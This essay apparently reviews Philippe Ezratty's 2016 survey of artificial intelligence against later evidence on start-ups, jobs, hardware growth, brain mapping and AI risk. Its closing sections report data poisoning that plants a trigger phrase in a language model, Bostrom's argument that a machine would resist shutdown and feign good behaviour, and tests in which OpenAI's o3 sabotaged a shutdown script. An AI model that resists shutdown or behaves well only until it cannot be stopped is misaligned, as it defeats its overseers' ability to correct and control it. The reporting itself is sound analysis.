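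Yseop partly answered the first question by saying that the engine was its own. The data are the customer's, and they probably need little preparation because the customer has already arranged them in a chart. Neither the advertising nor Ezratty's account answers the fourth question. When Ezratty asked the company how Savvy worked, its explanation involved a "second-order" inference engine and genetic algorithms. He then wrongly explained genetic algorithms as a way of combining the states of two neurons, though they don't need neurons. He also calls Savvy a conversational agent in part 6. Even a persistent buyer with direct access to the company could therefore end up confused.

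The questions remain useful. For many AI products today, the answer to the first is that the company rents a language model from a much larger one. But a vendor could answer all four well and still sell something that does not work, because the list omits the question a buyer most needs to ask, which is how often the system is right on the buyer's own cases, compared with a competent person or a simpler program.

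### Start-ups, acquisitions and French policy

The VentureScanner map that Ezratty used in part 4 divided the market into 13 segments. The largest were machine learning for particular industries, with 260 companies, and language processing, with 232. Nearly all the companies sold to other businesses, and he thought that fraud detection and the prediction of consumer behaviour were already overcrowded. Some start-ups had relabelled "big data" projects as AI. AI received $1.2 billion in 2015, about 2% of the $59 billion he reported for investment in American start-ups. Funding seemed to him to have peaked that year, but it had not. The French economy ministry's Direction générale des entreprises reported in *Intelligence Artificielle* (2019) that public and private investment in AI had grown tenfold in five years.

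The most famous purchase in part 5 is Google's acquisition of DeepMind in 2014 for $625 million. Ezratty counted about fifty employees, a dozen of them machine-learning researchers, and calculated a price of about $50 million per researcher, when young start-ups usually sold for $1 million to $2 million per developer. His figure divides the whole price among the twelve researchers. Divided among all the staff, it comes to $12.5 million each, which is still far above the usual price. He regarded DeepMind as a research laboratory whose victory at Go was good publicity. Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and it has since developed the Gemini models, so the price now looks low.

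In France, Ezratty found good public research at the computer science institute Inria and the national research centre CNRS, but thought it was scattered and short of practical goals, unlike American military research, which at least worked to a specification. Many of the French start-ups he listed applied known techniques to online shopping, marketing or connected devices. He advised giving up on building a French Google, Facebook or operating system and investing in AI, where nobody yet owned the dominant platforms. In the epilogue to part 9, he added that France had to be among the first to create large worldwide platforms, and that many unrelated business applications would not be enough.

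Ezratty's advice was sound, but for several years few followed it successfully. Apple bought Regaind, one of the start-ups on his list, and the American speaker maker Sonos bought Snips. Dataiku, which had raised $3.5 million when he listed it, reached a valuation of $4.6 billion in 2021. Mistral AI, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023 to build general language models, most closely matches his recommendation. The survey's main gap is China. Part 5 covers only American buyers, leaving out Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, although Chinese companies now make the strongest models that anyone can download. It also omits OpenAI, which was then four months old.

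### Jobs at risk

In part 9 Ezratty reviewed books and reports on automation, including one book that he admitted he had not read. Some forecasts put the loss at between a third and more than half of salaried jobs within about twenty years. He expected real losses, but fewer than the most alarming forecasts, because a job disappears only if automating it is profitable, and innovation takes time. Start-ups first target occupations that are both easy to automate and numerous, so lorry drivers are at risk sooner than physiotherapists. Lower prices can also expand a market, as he expected in law and health care, and the world was already short of doctors.

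Ezratty was somewhat concerned about jobs because much work consists of repetitive tasks that machines could take over long before anyone built AGI. The share of the French population in agriculture had fallen from 36% to under 3% in half a century. Strong post-war growth created other jobs for those workers, but he doubted that the same would happen in the next wave of automation.

Ezratty's best evidence for slow automation was Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles electronics for other brands. In 2011 it announced a million robots for its Chinese factories, but four years later it had installed only 50,000, or 5% of that target. He noted that this didn't prove Foxconn would never reach its goal. The shortfall also doesn't show that few jobs were lost. Less than two weeks after part 9 appeared, a Chinese local official said that one Foxconn factory in Kunshan had used robots to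 cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000.

Ezratty was less careful with the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016). He reported that in the United States 7.1 million administrative jobs would disappear by 2020 and technology would create only 2 million. The Forum's figures covered fifteen large economies, and office and administrative work made up only about two-thirds of the losses. He was right to be suspicious of such numbers in general. He also cited a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which some experts thought that half of all jobs were under threat by 2025, but American unemployment stayed below 5% that year.

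Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support Ezratty on the overall scale of AI's effect on jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, followed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

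Ezratty was less accurate about which workers would suffer first. He expected it to be professional drivers and cashiers, followed by many service workers, and relied on a chart from the White House's 2016 economic report in which low-paid work faced the greatest risk. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but people still drive almost all lorries. Language models are best at writing, programming and answering questions, which is office work. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic, found in *Labor market impacts of AI* that the most exposed workers were better educated and better paid than average. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among these workers, only tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people.

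The signs are stronger in American payroll records. One of the books Ezratty reviewed was *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) later found, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Economists still argue over how much of this is due to AI and how much to higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom. AI systems have also improved considerably since these researchers collected their data, so the small overall effects may not last.

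Ezratty advised choosing work that calls for creativity, initiative and empathy, and preferably mastering, or even building, the digital tools that do the automating. The payroll study found that the number of young software developers had dropped by nearly a fifth from its late-2022 peak, one of the steepest falls it recorded.

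## Moore's law, copying the brain and the danger of AI

Ezratty expected automation to eliminate jobs well before any singularity, and he doubted that the singularity was near. In parts 7 and 8 he argued that everyday hardware was improving more slowly than the forecasts assumed, that nobody knew how to copy a brain, and that AI's famous victories were narrow.

### Laptops, phones and data centres

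Ray Kurzweil and other futurists base their forecasts largely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They extend it to computing power in general. In part 1, Ezratty gave Kurzweil's date for the singularity as "2030-2014", an obvious slip that he changed to 2030–2040 in the ebook. Kurzweil's book gives 2045.

In part 8, Ezratty tested Moore's law on consumer products by comparing a 2006 Asus laptop with a similarly priced one from 2016, and the first iPhone, from 2007, with the iPhone 6S from 2015. Doubling every two years would give a factor of 2⁵ = 32 over the laptops' ten years and 2⁴ = 16 over the phones' eight. Something that improves by a factor *g* in *t* years doubles every *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years. For the laptop processor, this gives 10 × 0.693 ÷ 1.308 = 5.3 years.

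| Component | Period | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop processor | 10 years | 3.7× | 5.3 years |
| Laptop graphics | 10 years | 12× | 2.8 years |
| Laptop Wi-Fi | 10 years | 24× | 2.2 years |
| iPhone processor | 8¼ years | 18× | 2.0 years |

The iPhone processor almost exactly matched a doubling every two years, although Ezratty concluded that everything except mobile data speed fell far short of that rate. He also overstated the growth of hard disk capacity, which rose from 1 to 8 terabytes between 2009 and 2016 by his dates. That is a factor of 2³, or a doubling every 2.3 years, but he calculated it as 2⁴ and concluded that Moore's law held. Batteries improved the most slowly, taking about 20 years to quadruple their energy density.

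He also cited a forecast from *The Economist* that silicon transistors might stop shrinking in about a dozen years, at 5 nanometres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was mass-producing "5 nm" chips by 2020 and "2 nm" chips by the end of 2025, but these labels now identify generations of chips and no longer give the size of any part.

Consumer devices were the wrong thing to measure in any case, because developers train large AI models on thousands of processors at once. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database last updated in September 2025, the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grew about 7,000-fold between 2010 and 2016, part of the decade in which Ezratty's laptop processor became 3.7 times faster. For the leading language models, training computation has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in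 total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

Most of this growth in training computation comes from spending. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, close to the pace of Moore's law. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives 5.2, roughly the yearly growth factor for training computation, though the figures cover different periods.

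Ezratty had set supercomputers aside because their builders had almost unlimited budgets and made only one of each. AI companies later had similar budgets. He came close to anticipating this when he wrote that it is easier to spread a heavy calculation over servers, as Apple did with Siri, than to run it on a laptop or phone.

His worry about cost has held up better. He cited an extrapolation in which a supercomputer as powerful as the brain might cost more than Germany's annual output. Growth in spending has a limit. If a model costs $500 million to train and costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, one trained ten years later would cost about $138 trillion, more than the world's annual output. Epoch AI expects current trends to last until 2030. The hardware argument may therefore still apply to the 2030s, but it was a poor guide to the ten years after 2016.

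### Copying a brain

Kurzweil also hoped that people would one day become immortal by transferring their minds to machines. Ezratty regarded this as a fantasy and explained why in part 7. Neurons hold information as chemical and electrical differences, and the gaps between neurons measure only nanometres. To copy a living brain, a scanner would have to read these differences from outside without damaging anything. The scanners of 2016 resolved details of about a millimetre, which was a million times too coarse, and their resolution was not improving exponentially. Scientists also disagreed on whether memories lie in the neurons or in the synapses, the connections between them.

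Ezratty gave two conflicting counts of the synapses in an adult brain, 10 trillion in one passage and 100 to 1,000 trillion in another. The lower number is inconsistent with his other figures. He put 30 billion neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, with 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each, which makes 150 to 450 trillion synapses in the cortex alone. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, since even 10 trillion synapses were far more than any scanner could capture.

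Researchers have since mapped brain tissue at the scale he had in mind, but only after removing it and preserving it in chemicals. They cut the tissue into slices a few dozen nanometres thick, photograph the slices with electron microscopes and use AI to trace the neurons from one slice to the next. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The same year a team from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex that surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 500 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of many of the neurons while the mouse was alive, but had to kill it to map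 the connections.

Scanners for living people have improved much less. In 2024 the French research agency CEA presented brain images from Iseult, an unusually powerful magnetic resonance scanner. The images showed details as small as 0.2 millimetres, still about 10,000 times the width of the gap at a synapse, in slices one millimetre thick. Ezratty was also right to doubt the European Union's Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate the brain and seemed to him spread across too many laboratories. It ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

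Ezratty himself explained why none of this rules out AGI. Like LeCun, he compared AI to aviation. An airliner flies at 1,000 km/h without flapping its wings, while an eagle reaches 120 km/h by his figures, but uses energy better and can land almost anywhere. People can build a machine that does a bird's job, in some ways better, without copying the bird. Ezratty added that nobody needs to master the lowest level of the brain to simulate the higher ones, just as chemists do not need to understand the Higgs boson.

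This concession also weakens his use of Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher who argued in 2015 that machines would not overtake the brain this century. Dettmers based his case on how much computation happens inside each neuron, which matters much less if a machine can get the same results by simpler means than simulating neurons.

### AlphaGo, proofs and experiments

Ezratty wrote that the victories of IBM's Watson at *Jeopardy!* and of AlphaGo at Go looked like great leaps but were "modest" and very specialised advances, especially at Go. AlphaGo could only play Go, but he judged it by that task, and its method turned out to be far more general. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Two months later a single program, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi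 in the same way. DeepMind then adapted the approach to mathematical proofs, and in 2024 its systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Ezratty also sought reassurance in Piero Scaruffi's book *Demystifying Machine Intelligence*. According to Ezratty, Scaruffi thought that AI's progress came mostly from more powerful machines and very little from better algorithms, and that belief in the singularity was a new form of religion. The first claim is a reason to expect slow progress only if computing power also grows slowly, which it did not. The second may explain why some people want to believe in the singularity, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

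Ezratty's own, better argument was that intelligence needs contact with the world to develop, not only a computer, because people form theories and then test them by experiment. Sometimes the test comes half a century or more later, as with gravitational waves and the Higgs boson. No machine could yet do this over such long periods.

His argument hardly applies to mathematics, which needs no experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. They proved that a smooth outside force can drive the standard equations of fluid flow to infinite speeds. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) also reported a dispute over credit between OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who says the company adopted his method. OpenAI denies having seen his work. In November a start-up's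 AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI that month.

These are results about equations and numbers. A computer can check their proofs step by step, but only measurements of real water can show how well the equations describe it.

Machines have also begun to do experiments. In 2009 researchers in Wales reported that their robot Adam had formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in its own laboratory. Ezratty's claim was therefore true in 2016 only because he limited it to long periods. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory, learned from the results over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

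Experiments remain the slow part, as he expected. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. But a test lasting fifty years is an odd standard for a single machine, since no individual scientist could meet it either. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and thousands of others detected it in 2012.

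### What Ezratty thought was dangerous

In the ebook, Ezratty added "But for how long?" to his remark that the variety of AI systems protects people "for now", and large language models have since made that a fair question.

Ezratty considered ordinary security a more immediate risk. Attackers could feed false information to an AI system and alter its behaviour, for instance in a difficult medical diagnosis, and he imagined antivirus programs for machine learning. A few weeks earlier, in March 2016, users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release. Later research showed that his concern was justified. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.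 The number hardly changed with the size of the model.

Ezratty reasoned that a robot running only as a simulation is harmless, but that it becomes dangerous if it holds a weapon and "evil forces" have programmed it. He therefore thought a kill switch, or emergency stop, for AI should above all cut its links to the physical world. He admitted that nothing was certain, because people tend to automate everything. Earlier in the article he had mentioned Skynet, the program in the *Terminator* films that starts a nuclear war. Skynet spreads over millions of computers, so disconnecting one robot would not stop it.

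People who feared losing control argued that it could happen without evil programmers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that a capable machine would have grounds to resist a shutdown whatever its goal, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. If it understood its situation, it might also behave well until nobody could stop it. A kill switch would then fail in the situation it was built for. Ezratty listed the book in the ebook but did not discuss its argument. He also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. He left out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is what the dispute is about.

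In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Training that rewards models for finishing tasks may explain this. The tests were artificial, but they show that a model can resist a stop command without anyone intending it to.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the wider risk in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misaligned behaviour low as of July 2026. But this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and METR had less faith in the safeguards. This protection is again only "for now", because it weakens as the models improve.

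Others are more alarmed. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This is one expert's judgement and hard to check in advance, but it counts against Ezratty's claim in the ebook that AI specialists were often the optimists and that most people predicting superintelligence came from outside the field. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work Ezratty had cited, now gives similar warnings.

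Ezratty also cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who feared that people would hand too much authority to machines that were not their superiors. Dennett saw this as the real danger, rather than superintelligent machines. It has already happened on a small scale. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The two dangers are connected, however, because the more decisions people delegate while machines are weak, the harder it will be to take those decisions back if machines become strong.

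### OpenAI and the risk of doing nothing

Ezratty described OpenAI as a non-governmental organisation that Elon Musk had created to monitor the development of AI, with $1 billion and a duty to do some research. OpenAI's founding statement of December 2015 instead describes a non-profit research company meant to "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity. It named Sam Altman and Musk as co-chairs and listed several other backers. The $1 billion was the total pledged, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

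The mistake matters because OpenAI set out to build advanced AI itself and became one of the leading developers. Ezratty's scepticism about the project was sounder than his description of it, because he compared it to founding an organisation to make capitalism responsible, and OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019.

Ezratty also wrote, incorrectly, that Musk and Bill Gates had asked in 2015 for a pause in technology. Gates had said he was concerned about superintelligence, and Musk had signed an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI. The well-known letter asking for a pause, which Musk also signed, dates from March 2023.

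Near the end of part 8, Ezratty asked whether the greatest risk might be to do nothing. By then he had turned from safety to industrial competition. He went on to discuss whether France and Europe were leading in chips, sensors and software, and the need for investment and many parallel bets. In the ebook he added that the state should create good conditions for innovation without managing it in detail. A country can fall behind in an industry and also be endangered by its products, so Ezratty's question does not settle how fast anyone should develop AI.

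### The epilogue and the twelve myths

In the epilogue to the 2016 ebook, Ezratty complained that people drew sweeping conclusions from AlphaGo and Watson, even predicting the end of humanity. He had the impression that recent successes owed far more to hardware than to algorithms, but suspected he thought so because algorithms are hard to explain to outsiders. AI seemed to him as important as earlier waves such as cloud computing, big data and connected objects. That comparison looks too modest now that more than a billion people use AI. He also warned against resisting technology, citing the Ottoman Empire's three-century delay in adopting printing, and ended by saying that forecasts are often wrong.

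Sixteen months later, in *Douze mythes de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Twelve myths of artificial intelligence", 2017), Ezratty went through claims he was tired of hearing. The first was that AI's algorithms had not changed in twenty years. He wrote that deep learning had kept evolving since 2006, whereas in part 8 he had called its progress slow in principle. He had also become more critical of Watson for Oncology, pointing out that other scientists had failed to reproduce about 90% of the results in 53 major cancer studies and that a system fed on such research could be dangerous.

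His view of hardware had also changed. A speaker at a business conference had claimed that AI became 100 times more productive every year. Ezratty answered that Nvidia's newest graphics processor trained an image-recognition network only 2.4 times faster than the previous one. But he added that 40 of the new processors together would be about 100 times faster than a single old one, a kind of growth that his comparison of laptops and phones had missed.

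Other opinions stayed the same. Ezratty repeated his description of OpenAI almost word for word. He still rejected the idea that AGI must follow from faster computers, because it reduces intelligence to a single scale of computing power. He also called AI a "free rider" on human knowledge, citing AlphaGo, which used 150,000 games by strong players. Less than three weeks later, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

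Ezratty conceded that some AI systems might one day build up advanced knowledge through their own experiments. This was a more open position than he took in part 8, but he did not think it brought the singularity any closer. In 2018 he was still recommending his practical guide as a break from endless discussions about a singularity in 2045.
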